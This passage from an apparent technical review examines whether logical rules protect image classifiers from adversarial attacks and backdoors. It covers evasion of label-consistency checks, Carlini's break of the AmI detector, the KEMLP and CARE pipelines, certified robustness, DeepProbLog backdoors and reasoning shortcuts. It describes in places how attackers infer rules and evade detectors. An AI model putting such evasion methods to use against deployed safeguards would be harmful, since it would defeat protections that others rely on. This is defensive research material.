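| the chosen label and related labels | free to change | 100% | 45.0% |

If an attacker removes only the label "bicycle", holding the other labels fixed makes the attack easier to catch, because "wheeled vehicle" remains without the label that supported it. If the attacker also removes the broader labels that depended on "bicycle", holding the rest fixed prevents contradictions elsewhere. The attacker therefore aims to change the smallest set of labels that gives a wrong answer while still satisfying the rules.

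The check also failed to detect this attack in every case on two other networks, where the attack succeeded on 93% and 94% of the photographs. On NUS-WIDE, a collection with 116 labels including the broader ones, the attack succeeded on at least 98% of the photographs for all three networks, and the check again detected none.

Following the rules hardly hindered these attackers, unlike the informed attacker on ANIMALS. One likely reason is that an attacker has only a few related labels to change in a plain hierarchy. Ordinary photographs can also break the rule that a broad label needs a narrower one. For example, a network with no label for tractors might correctly label a tractor only as "vehicle". Mahmood and Elhamifar measured detection only on attacked photographs, so their results don't show how many false alarms the check would cause.

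Context checks have a similar weakness. They reject a photograph if the objects a network detects in it don't fit together. *ADC* (2021) describes attacks that typically fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the context checks more than 80% of the time. Even when the attacker has tampered with the training data, as in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), rules can block only the wrong answers that violate them.

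### What an attacker needs to know

Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't have the rules, and they call the difficulty of inferring them an open question. Their alarm can also use labels that users never see. For example, a program might show users only an animal's species but also check whether the network detected feathers or hooves.

However, common-sense rules are hard to keep secret, because anyone can guess a rule such as "cats are animals". Mahmood and Elhamifar's hierarchy comes from WordNet, which is public, and the ANIMALS rules come from a published benchmark.

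Attackers can also learn rules from data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that did this for network traffic and phishing websites. It starts with a large set of possible rules and deletes each one that a genuine example breaks. With animal labels, for instance, a single photograph labelled "dog" but not "husky" would make it delete dog → husky but keep husky → dog. The program needs no examples of illegal combinations. Some of the remaining rules may be false, but an attacker who obeys too many rules still won't trigger the alarm.

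An attacker may not need a list of rules. An attack that produced all the labels a real photograph of a cat would have, instead of "cat" alone, would satisfy every true rule. Hidden labels make this harder, but an attacker could estimate them with a substitute network.

Sheatsley and colleagues did find that rules can make attacks harder. Up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules, and enforcing those rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%. But these rules describe the inputs. For example, network messages sent with one protocol, UDP, can't carry the control flags of another, TCP, so an attacker has to obey this rule to produce a message that could really exist. The rule cat → animal limits only the labels, not the pixels of a photograph, and the attacks on Pascal-VOC show how easily an attacker can satisfy rules of that kind.

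### Comparing two versions of a face recognizer

Another way to detect attacks is to check for disagreement between two networks instead of between labels. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced such a system for face recognition, called AmI. They assumed that a genuine identification depends on features people can recognize, such as the eyes and nose, while an attack exploits other signals inside the network.

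AmI first finds the neurons linked to each facial feature. For the nose, it swaps noses between photographs and records which neurons change, then puts the same nose on different faces and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons that pass both tests count as linked to the nose. AmI then copies the network, strengthening the effect of the linked neurons and weakening that of the others. If the original and the copy identify different people, AmI rejects the photograph. Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of attacks on average across seven types, and rejected 9.91% of unaltered photographs.

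*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. Carlini attacked only the original network, aiming for confident mistakes, and kept trying until the adjusted copy made the same mistake. This worked for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%. The attack did not exploit how AmI works, and Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient.

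Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested AmI and traced much of its reported success to one setting, which controls how strongly the copy emphasizes the facial features. With the default value, AmI detected 19% to 66% of attacks, depending on the type, compared with the 85% to 98% that Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and Ye could match the reported figures only by choosing a different value for most types of attack, which a defender could not do without knowing which attack to expect.

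They also found a value at which AmI caught every successful attack in a new test, including three it had missed with the default setting. But at that value, AmI also flagged 4,948 of the test's 5,385 altered photographs that had not fooled the original network.

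## Do extra classifiers linked by rules make a system harder to fool?

An alarm can only reject a photograph whose labels contradict each other, but a system with enough separate evidence may be able to correct the mistake. If stickers on a stop sign make a classifier label it a speed limit sign, another classifier that detects the octagonal shape can help correct the error.

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind, called KEMLP, and described it in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Its main classifier chooses among 12 types of road sign, while 18 helper networks detect borders and contents, such as an octagon, an arrow or the digits "50".

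### How the vote works

KEMLP uses rules in two directions. Among the 12 signs, only stop signs are octagonal, which gives the rules octagon → stop sign and stop sign → octagon. The first rule counts against every other sign when a helper detects an octagon, and the second counts against "stop sign" when a helper doesn't detect one.

Six of the signs have a unique border. The other six share theirs, so for these the first kind of rule uses the sign's content, as in digits 50 → speed limit 50. Each sign has exactly one rule in each direction.

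The helpers receive only part of the picture. A program first cuts the sign out of its background with GrabCut, an older image-editing algorithm that uses no neural network. It then keeps only the sign's border or the outlines of its content, and a small network classifies what is left.

KEMLP combines the classifiers' answers in a Markov logic network. It scores each possible sign by adding the main classifier's weight if that classifier chose the sign, and subtracting the weight of every rule the sign breaks. Suppose stickers make the main classifier answer "speed limit 50", but the helpers still detect an octagon and no red ring. With invented weights of 2 for the main classifier and 1.5 for each rule, the scores are as follows.

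| evidence | stop sign | speed limit 50 |
|---|---|---|
| main classifier's answer | 0 | +2 |
| octagon → stop sign | 0 | −1.5 |
| stop sign → octagon | 0 | 0 |
| speed limit 50 → red ring | 0 | −1.5 |
| **total** | 0 | −1 |

"Stop sign" wins, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73 if these are the only two candidates. But one more mistake would reverse the result. If the helper for octagon → stop sign missed the octagon, "speed limit 50" would have a total of +0.5 and a probability of 0.62.

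The weights therefore matter a great deal, but ordinary training pictures are poor data for setting them. The main classifier is almost always right on such pictures, so training would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues avoided this by randomly changing the main classifier's answer on a share of the training examples, which forced the system to rely on the helpers too.

### How much more helpers could add

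Gürel and colleagues also analyse a simplified yes-or-no problem, such as whether a sign is a stop sign. There are n helpers for each direction of rule; one group can vote only yes and the other only no. Let α be the chance that a helper votes when its vote would be right, and ε the chance that it votes when it would be wrong. Half the inputs are attacked. The main classifier is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every attacked one, so it provides no useful information overall and gets a weight of zero.

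The published theorem gives the system an accuracy of at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

For α = 0.8, ε = 0.3 and n = 10, this is 0.993. However, the proof contains a slip. There are 2n independent votes, n in each direction, but the proof applies the inequality as if there were n. The corrected bound is

1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²)

which gives 0.918 for the same numbers. The exact accuracy, with ties settled at random, is 0.9915. This is much better than the corrected bound but slightly below the published minimum. The main conclusion survives the correction: accuracy approaches 100% as the number of helpers grows, provided that α is larger than ε.

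A second theorem gives a condition that guarantees the whole system beats its main classifier. With the same α, ε and main classifier, the condition requires at least 14 helpers in each direction. The road-sign system has only one rule in each direction per sign, so it can't meet the condition unless the main classifier's overall accuracy is below about 25%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental results, though a system can do well without meeting the condition.

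### When the helpers fail together

Both theorems assume that the classifiers make independent errors once the correct answer and the presence of an attack are known. This is a strong assumption for classifiers that process the same photograph. In KEMLP, the two octagon helpers share the GrabCut step that cuts out the sign, so if it removes a corner, both may miss the octagon.

Suppose a share ρ of attacks fools the main classifier and all the helpers at once, so that every vote supports the same wrong answer. The system then gets all of these inputs wrong, which means that

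accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − ρ

If ρ is 10%, accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many helpers there are. If errors are independent on the remaining attacks, the corrected theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least (1 − ρ)(1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²)), which is 83% for the earlier numbers. Adding helpers can raise the second factor, but only helpers that fail under different attacks can reduce ρ.

An attack on the main classifier alone can't be used to measure ρ, because it isn't designed to fool the helpers. The experimental results therefore depend heavily on which classifiers each attack targets.

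### Tests on road signs

In the most striking test, Gürel and colleagues digitally added stickers from an earlier attack to 40 pictures of stop signs. The main classifier recognized 2 of the altered signs (5%), and KEMLP recognized 35 (87.5%). Both recognized every unaltered sign. But the stickers came from an attack on the main classifier, and stickers on the face of a sign can leave its outline intact. An attacker who knew that helper classifiers were checking for an octagon would probably try to disguise the outline too.

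The other tests used 3,888 pictures of German signs. In the table, "strength" is the most that an attack could change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| test | main classifier | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary pictures | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| attack on the main classifier, strength 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| attack on the main classifier, strength 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| attack on a copy of the whole system, strength 8 | 60.5% | 76.2% |
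| attack on a copy of the whole system, strength 32 | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| lower contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

The attacks on the main classifier used complete knowledge of that network but didn't target the helpers. The 28.7-point gain at strength 8 therefore mainly shows that changes designed to fool one network often fail against others that receive different parts of the picture.

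Only one kind of test targeted the whole system. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate KEMLP's answers, attacked the substitute, and gave the altered pictures to KEMLP. This attack was weaker than the one that targeted only the main classifier. At strength 8, KEMLP got 76.2% of the pictures right under the substitute attack and 71.8% under the other.

Gürel and colleagues say they couldn't attack the whole system directly with standard methods because steps such as GrabCut have no usable gradient. The missing gradient makes an attack less convenient, but it isn't good evidence of safety. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients showed that an attacker can often replace such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. KEMLP's accuracy against an attacker who does this to all the helpers at once is unknown.

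The rows for fog, contrast and brightness involve no attacker. Gürel and colleagues tried 15 types of corruption and reported only these three, because the others lowered the main classifier's accuracy by less than 10 points. The gain was large for contrast but only 1.9 points for fog. Fog may blur the sign's border and content together, so it probably removes the evidence the helpers use too.

The researchers tried several values for the share of changed answers in training and reported the best result for each type of test. A defender couldn't pick the best value this way, because they wouldn't know which attack to expect. But the researchers also report gains over the main classifiers across 46 attacks and corruptions with the share fixed at one half, so picking the best value for each test can't explain the whole improvement.

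Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, is a useful comparison because it needs no rules. One main classifier trained this way got 71.9% right at strength 8, almost exactly the same as KEMLP with an ordinary main classifier, but only 84.5% right on ordinary pictures. Adding the helpers to this classifier raised accuracy to 85.6% at strength 8 and 94.7% on ordinary pictures, so the methods can complement each other. But in the attack on a copy of the whole system at strength 32, adding the helpers to the same classifier lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 68.4%.

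### What part of KEMLP's gain comes from the rules?

Unlike the main classifier, the helpers have their own training labels, receive only part of the picture, and are linked to the signs by rules. Gürel and colleagues didn't test these three differences separately. They note that GrabCut and the edge detector still extract the border and content correctly from attacked pictures, so preparing the pictures this way may account for much of the gain.

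In KEMLP's vote, each sign's total is a weighted sum of the classifiers' yes-or-no answers plus a constant, so an ordinary linear classifier given the same answers could learn exactly the same vote from examples. Writing the rules by hand still has advantages, since the designer knows which properties to detect and the system has fewer weights to learn. But a fair test of the rules would compare KEMLP with a linear classifier that uses the same helpers.

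### Certificates for a single classifier

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the answer, so it rules out any attack within that size, which testing with attacks can't do. The usual measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a size of 2 allows a change of about 1.3 levels out of 255 in every value, or a change from one end of the scale to the other in four values.

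Randomized smoothing is a common way to produce certificates. The program adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the next most common has probability p₂, the guarantee covers changes up to size

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. More noise can increase the guaranteed radius, but it also makes the picture harder to classify.

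Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of test pictures for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed against attacks of that size. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack, including one that targets every part of the certified system.

### Passing the guarantees through the rules

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied how to certify several classifiers connected by rules. They begin with each classifier separately. If smoothing gives a label a probability of p, an attack of size C can move that probability only within the range

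Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

A probability of 0.9 can therefore fall to 0.61 if C equals σ and to 0.24 if C is twice σ. The next step is to find the worst result after the rules combine these probabilities.

Suppose separate classifiers for dog and husky both output 0.9, and the only rule is husky → dog. Conditioning on this rule divides the probability of each legal assignment by the total for all legal assignments, which is 1 − p(husky)(1 − p(dog)). Both final probabilities fall whenever either input falls, so the worst case occurs when both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges. The table gives the final probabilities in this worst case.

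| attack | dog, no rule | dog, with rule | husky, no rule | husky, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| size σ on both classifiers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| size 2σ on the dog classifier only | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The rule greatly strengthens the guarantee for "dog", because the husky classifier provides a second source of evidence. But it weakens the guarantee for "husky", because an attacker can now lower the probability of "husky" through the dog classifier as well. In the second row, the husky classifier alone can guarantee that "husky" stays above 0.5, but the system with the rule cannot.

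With more labels, the worst case may be much harder to find. The final probability is a fraction Z₁/Z, where Z₁ is the total weight of the assignments in which the answer is "yes" and Z is the total weight of all assignments. An attack changes both. Dividing the largest possible Z₁ by the smallest possible Z gives an upper bound, but this may be far too high because there may be no single attack that produces both extremes. Yang and colleagues tighten the bound by adding terms that cancel when the top and bottom of the fraction refer to the same attack. A program then searches for the terms that give the lowest upper bound, and finds a lower bound in a similar way.

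This method requires exact values of Z₁ and Z, which can be hard to compute for general rules. Yang and colleagues prove that no general shortcut is likely, because checking robustness is at least as hard as estimating the probabilities themselves. The proof adds an adjustable weight β in favour of "yes", which makes its probability

e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁)

where Z₀ is the total weight of the "no" assignments. This probability changes fastest when it equals one half, which happens at β = log(Z₀/Z₁). A fast robustness checker would make it possible to find the value of β at which the answer is most sensitive. That value gives the ratio of Z₀ to Z₁, and so the original probability. Checking robustness is therefore as hard as counting in general.

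### Primates and share prices

Yang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 classifiers, one for each kind and one for each of seven broader groups, and connected them with hierarchy and exclusion rules. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 on 10% of the classifiers was 82.9% with the rules and 47.6% without them. When the attack targeted half the classifiers, the figures were 55.8% and 46.4%.

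The attack in this test is unusual because it alters the picture for only some of the classifiers. This could happen if the classifiers used separate cameras, but an attacker who alters a single photograph alters it for every classifier. The results without rules hardly change with the share of classifiers attacked, which suggests that they cover only the attacked classifiers, while the combined system could rely on the others. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the rules would help when all the classifiers see the same photograph.

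A certified answer can also be wrong. In the test with 10% of the classifiers attacked, the system could guarantee 94.5% of its answers against any permitted attack, but only 82.9% were both guaranteed and correct, so nearly 12% were guaranteed but wrong. Without the rules, every guaranteed answer was correct.

Whether the rules help also depends on the type of mistake. If an attack makes the system mistake a gorilla for a siamang, a smaller ape, the label "great ape" contradicts that answer. But if an attack changes "gorilla" to "chimpanzee", the broader labels still fit, so the rules can't help the system choose between gorilla and chimpanzee.

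A second test used news stories about nine companies. Three text classifiers extracted a share's closing price, its percentage change, and whether it had risen. The rules were arithmetic. For example, yesterday's price and the percentage change determine today's price. Without an attack, the rules raised the accuracy of the extracted prices from 91.3% to 100%.

Yang and colleagues then lowered each classifier's confidence in its top answer by up to 0.9. Certified accuracy was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without them. This is better evidence for the rules, because the attack affected every classifier and the arithmetic connects separate facts. But the attack changed the confidence values directly and never raised confidence in a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the story.

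### Certifying the whole system at once

CARE, the system by Zhang and colleagues, treats all the classifiers and the reasoning step as one large classifier and applies randomized smoothing to the whole, so it avoids passing separate guarantees through the rules. Every classifier receives the same noisy picture, so the guarantee covers an attack on all of them at once.

CARE also replaces exact reasoning with a graph neural network, which passes information between labels that share a rule. The graph network's running time grows in proportion to the number of connections, so it can handle many more rules. But it only approximates the Markov logic network, and its outputs can still break rules. The certificate guarantees a stable answer, but that answer may be inconsistent with the other labels.

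The largest test used the 50 animals and 85 attributes of the newer Animals with Attributes collection, plus 28 broader groups and 1,590 rules. Another test used pictures of 50 five-letter words. Classifiers for individual letters supported a classifier for the whole word, and any three letters were enough to identify the word, so there was a lot of redundancy. If each letter classifier were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, at least three of the five would be right 84% of the time.

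Zhang and colleagues compared CARE with several smoothed classifiers. One of them, MultiTask, is a single network trained on the same extra labels but without the rules. The table shows certified accuracy.

| collection | size of change | best other method | MultiTask | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
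| harmful PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

CARE's gains for animals and words are very large, but its gain for road signs is only about one point, compared with almost 29 for KEMLP on the same 12 types of sign. The two tests differ in several ways, including the size of the change and the strength of the main classifier. CARE's certificate must also cover changes that affect the helpers, while KEMLP's best-known results do not.

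On PDF files, CARE more than doubled the certified accuracy of the best method that didn't use the additional labels. But MultiTask, which used the labels without the rules, came within one point of CARE, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labels.

### Separating the rules from the additional models

For the animals, neither additional labels nor additional networks alone explain the gain. MultiTask, which used the additional labels, did slightly worse than the best method without them. With σ = 0.5 and changes of size 1.6, increasing an ensemble of ordinary animal classifiers from 3 to 30 raised certified accuracy only from 22.4% to 23.4%, while a version of CARE whose main classifier used ordinary noise training reached 34.6%. Classifiers for different properties evidently help more than additional classifiers for the same task.

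Certified accuracy also rose with the number of helpers. With σ = 1 and changes of size 2, it was 22.8% for the ordinary smoothed classifier. CARE reached 29.2% with 10 randomly chosen helpers, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. But each additional helper came with its own rules, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the helpers and how much from the rules.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the reasoning step by replacing the graph network with a linear classifier that received the same outputs. At size 2, the linear classifier's certified accuracy was at most 36.4%, compared with 61.8% for CARE. Taken at face value, this would show that most of the gain comes from combining the evidence well.

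Two results cast doubt on this comparison. One version of the linear system has exactly the same reported results as MultiTask, a different system, at every noise level and every size of change, which looks like a copying error. The linear system also classified only 51.6% of unaltered animal images correctly with σ = 1, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary smoothed classifier. A well-trained linear classifier could have copied its main classifier's answer, so it shouldn't do this much worse.

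Even a reliable version of this test would compare a simple network with a more powerful one. CARE's graph network trains on correct labels as well as rules, and may learn useful combinations that the rules don't contain. A more direct test would keep the graph network and all the classifiers but scramble the rules. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would not come from the logic.

In the animal collection, the rules and the extra labels also come from the same table, which describes each kind of animal rather than each photograph. The attribute classifiers therefore learn different ways of grouping the 50 kinds of animal, and the rules record which animals belong to each group. This redundancy can still correct mistakes.

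Certification also takes a lot of computation. CARE needs at least 86 large networks for the animals, and each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph, so one picture requires at least 860,000 network runs. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but weaken the guarantee.

### Guarantees for sets of labels

*COLEP* (2024) combines rules with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes instead of one answer. This helps when a system can't guarantee a single class but can rule out most of the others. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to choose sets that contain the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%, provided that new inputs resemble those examples. An attack breaks this condition, so *COLEP* calculates upper and lower bounds on each label's probability after the reasoning step and provides a certified set for attacks up to a given size.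 The reasoning step uses circuits like those in the semantic probabilistic layer. The size of the sets matters as much as the guarantee, because a set containing every class is always correct but doesn't narrow down the answer.

Systems without rules can also provide guarantees for several labels. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) adds noise to a photograph many times and counts how often each label is among the classifier's top choices. It outputs the k most frequent labels and guarantees that they include at least a certain number of the true labels. On a standard collection of photographs, with k = 3 and changes up to size 0.5, it guaranteed 66.4% of the true labels, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method designed for single-label problems.

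This guarantee covers only the output's overlap with the true labels, so the output can still break the rules. Conditioning the output on the rules could remove a true label that the original certificate guaranteed, so the combined system would need a new certificate.

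## How can outputs obey every rule and still be wrong?

Rules exclude some answers, but they can't identify the correct one among those that remain. A network can misclassify a photograph without breaking a rule, its labels may not mean what their names suggest, and the rules themselves may be wrong.

### Wrong answers that the rules allow

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a network during training. The attacker adds a small change, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures false labels. The trained network then works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

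*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* tested whether DeepProbLog's logic program prevents this. The researchers compared DeepProbLog with plain networks that process pictures in the same way but have a learned final layer instead of the logic. The attacker could alter 10% of the training examples but not the logic program. There were four tasks:

- **Addition:** recognize a handwritten digit and add it to a given number from 0 to 9.
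- **Multiplication:** multiply the digit by the given number.
- **Clothing:** name the item in a picture, given a second item that must suit the same season and go on a different part of the body.
- **Driving:** detect 21 features of a road scene and choose which actions the car should take.

The four attacks use different triggers. BadNet adds a small patch, WaNet warps the picture slightly, ReFool adds a faint reflection, and FTrojan makes subtle changes across the whole picture. The table shows how often BadNet produced the answer the attacker wanted. The last column gives that answer's reachability, the largest share of inputs on which the logic allows it.

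| task | attacker's answer | plain network | DeepProbLog | reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| multiplication | 24 | 80.7% | 10% | 10% |
| addition | 9 | 99.8% | 10% | 11% |
| clothing | bag | 99.9% | 82% | 81% |
| clothing | T-shirt | 99.4% | 59% | 61% |
| driving | stop | 97.9% | 98% | 100% |
| driving | forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

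Reachability is easy to work out by hand for multiplication. The trigger affects only the picture, so the network can't adapt its misreading to the given number. The attacker's best plan is to make the network always output the same digit, the one that gives the desired answer for the most given numbers.

- To get 0, the attacker makes the network see a 0. Zero times any of the ten given numbers is 0, so the reachability is 10/10.
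- To get 13, the attacker needs 1 × 13, because 13 is prime. But 13 is neither a digit nor a possible given number, so the reachability is 0/10.
- To get 24, the attacker can use 3 × 8 or 4 × 6. Whichever digit the network sees, only one given number completes the product, so the reachability is 1/10.

In the clothing task, a bag goes with every item except another bag. Bags made up about 18% of the given items in the test, so about 82% of inputs were open to attack. The attack never worked when the given item was a bag, but it succeeded on at least 99.9% of inputs with any other given item.

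Some of the low success rates may overstate what the attacks achieved. FTrojan failed to plant a working trigger in the arithmetic tasks, even in the plain networks, yet its reported success rate for the answer 0 in multiplication was 19%. Of the 100 combinations of a digit and a given number, 19 have a product of 0. The reported rates therefore seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the one the attacker wanted, although the researchers' definition excludes them. The 10% for the answer 9 in addition could also arise without any attack. The result for 13 is unaffected, because no input has 13 as its correct answer.

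The logic gave the most protection when the answer also depended on information that the attacker couldn't change. In the driving task, every fact comes from the picture, so a trigger can produce any answer that the rules allow. The rules blocked the contradictory answer "forward and stop", but they didn't block a false "stop". Attackers exploit the same weakness when they change related labels together.

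### When any wrong answer will do

The researchers also tested untargeted attacks, which succeed if the trigger causes any mistake. They trained the networks to replace each answer with the next one in a fixed order. On addition, BadNet succeeded on 93% of inputs against DeepProbLog and 98% against the plain network. WaNet succeeded on 86% against DeepProbLog and 56% against the plain network. The logic can't stop this attack because reading every 4 as a 5 raises the sum by 1, whatever the given number is.

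The two kinds of system were about equally vulnerable on the driving task. On the clothing task, DeepProbLog reduced the success rates of the BadNet, WaNet and ReFool attacks from nearly 100% to between 74% and 78%.

The exception was multiplication, where WaNet succeeded on only 0.6% of inputs with DeepProbLog, compared with 83% for the plain network, and ReFool on 13% compared with 91%. BadNet still succeeded on 52%. The researchers attribute the difference to the large number of possible answers, but a more specific reason may be that the logic makes most of the attacker's training labels impossible. If the correct product is z × c, the attacker wants z × c + 1, which is a multiple of the given number c only when c is 1.

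Even when the attack failed, the network had learned to recognize the trigger. Pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster in DeepProbLog's internal features when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data. The logic kept the backdoor from changing the answer but didn't remove it from the network, so the backdoor could become dangerous if someone reused the network with different rules.

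### When labels mean the wrong thing

Many systems that combine networks with logic learn some of their labels indirectly. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise:

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ↔ stop

The training pictures are labeled only with whether the car should stop, so the network has to work out the labels for pedestrians and lights from the rule.

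| pedestrian | red light | action |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | go |
| yes | no | stop |
| no | yes | stop |
| yes | yes | stop |

Swapping the first two columns doesn't change any action. A network can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, labeling pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian" while always obeying the rule and making no mistakes about when to stop.

If the system only has to choose the right action under this rule, the shortcut does no harm. But *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical ambulance that reuses the network and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The network would classify a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would keep going. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* adds that the system's explanations would mislead people even in an ordinary car, because they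 would cite a red light when the car had stopped for a pedestrian.

### When do the rules settle the meanings?

Marconato and colleagues give a way to count the possible readings of the labels. Let g be the true combination of labels, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the action that follows from a combination under the rules. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

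Each function α that meets this condition is a possible reading. The correct reading, α(g) = g, always meets it, and any others that do are shortcuts.

In the driving example, the network must report "neither" when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, because no other combination leads to "go". For each of the three combinations that lead to "stop", it can report any of those three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the training data never showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could report any of the four combinations for that case, and there would be 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 readings.

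More pictures of the same combinations don't reduce this number. The rules determine the meanings only if the correct reading is the only one left. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a theorem that this condition is also sufficient for systems based on probability, including those that use the semantic loss. If the condition holds, a network that fits unlimited training data perfectly has learned the right meanings. The theorem assumes that each picture clearly determines its labels and that each combination of labels leads to exactly one answer.

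*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies readings that give each label a different meaning. The rules can single out the intended reading only if swapping two meanings always breaks a rule. The driving example fails this test, but passing it isn't enough. Suppose a network has three outputs, each standing for 0, 1 or 2, and each output after the first must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules.

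Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether the correct reading is the only one is coNP-complete, so no method is fast for every set of rules unless P = NP. Still, their program took about half a second or less to search for shortcuts in each of eight standard tasks. It found no one-to-one shortcuts in two tasks. In both driving tasks, it found at least 10,000 and stopped counting. The researchers used only a few artificial examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

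Shortcuts are a much smaller concern when every label has its own training examples, as in most of the animal tests described earlier. Even a few examples can be enough. In the MNIST test of the semantic loss, the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit allows any of the 3,628,800 ways to match the ten digit names to the ten shapes. The network learned the right match from the 100 labelled pictures.

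### Remedies for shortcuts, and what they cost

One remedy is to make each label depend only on its own part of the input. In the driving example, if the "pedestrian" output could respond only to pedestrians and the "red light" output only to red lights, the number of readings would fall from 27 to one. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two tasks, adding two handwritten digits and deciding whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. The training data for both tasks included every combination. Across three systems, between 83% and 100% of the networks that fitted the data almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. None did when they had to process each digit or bit separately.

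Processing each object separately is easy when digits are in separate pictures but harder when a pedestrian and a traffic light are in the same scene. It also isn't enough when the training data leaves out many combinations. In another test, the networks processed each digit separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. With the semantic loss, the network got almost every sum right but misread nearly every digit, with an F1 of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits.

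A second task that uses the same labels can remove the ambiguity. For example, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 have the same sum but different products. In a test with a few digit pairs, networks that learned only to add had an F1 of about 0% for the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply reached at least 98%. But the designer has to find a suitable second task and collect answers for it.

Another method trains the network to reconstruct the picture from its labels and extra information about style. This needs no additional labels, and it stops the network from reporting the same combination for two different situations, but it still allows one-to-one swaps. In the driving example, it would reduce the 27 readings to six, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. Reconstruction is also difficult for complex pictures.

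The most direct remedy is to label the pedestrians and lights in the training pictures. Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, using 21 intermediate labels such as "road clear" and "obstacle". They also tried an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the values of each label. The table shows F1 for the actions and for the intermediate labels.

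| training | actions | intermediate labels |
|---|---|---|
| actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| with entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| with intermediate labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| with both | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Training the network on the intermediate labels made it much more accurate at predicting them, but about three points less accurate at predicting actions. Someone who checked only the actions would therefore choose a network that predicts the intermediate labels less reliably. The labels used for training also have to be accurate. For left turns, people had often marked the relevant features as absent when they were present, and the training didn't fix the network's mistakes.

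A designer may not need to label everything. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four outputs that stand for the numbers 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. There are eight ways to assign a different number to each output that satisfy these rules, but only one remains once the correct numbers for the first and second outputs are known.

Their repair program works in the same way, fixing the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcuts remain. It needed only one or two fixes for each of the four tasks with digits, but it had to fix all 21 outputs for one of the driving tasks. It failed on the other driving task even after 100 steps, which is puzzling because that task also has 21 outputs and each step should fix a new one.

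### When the rule is wrong

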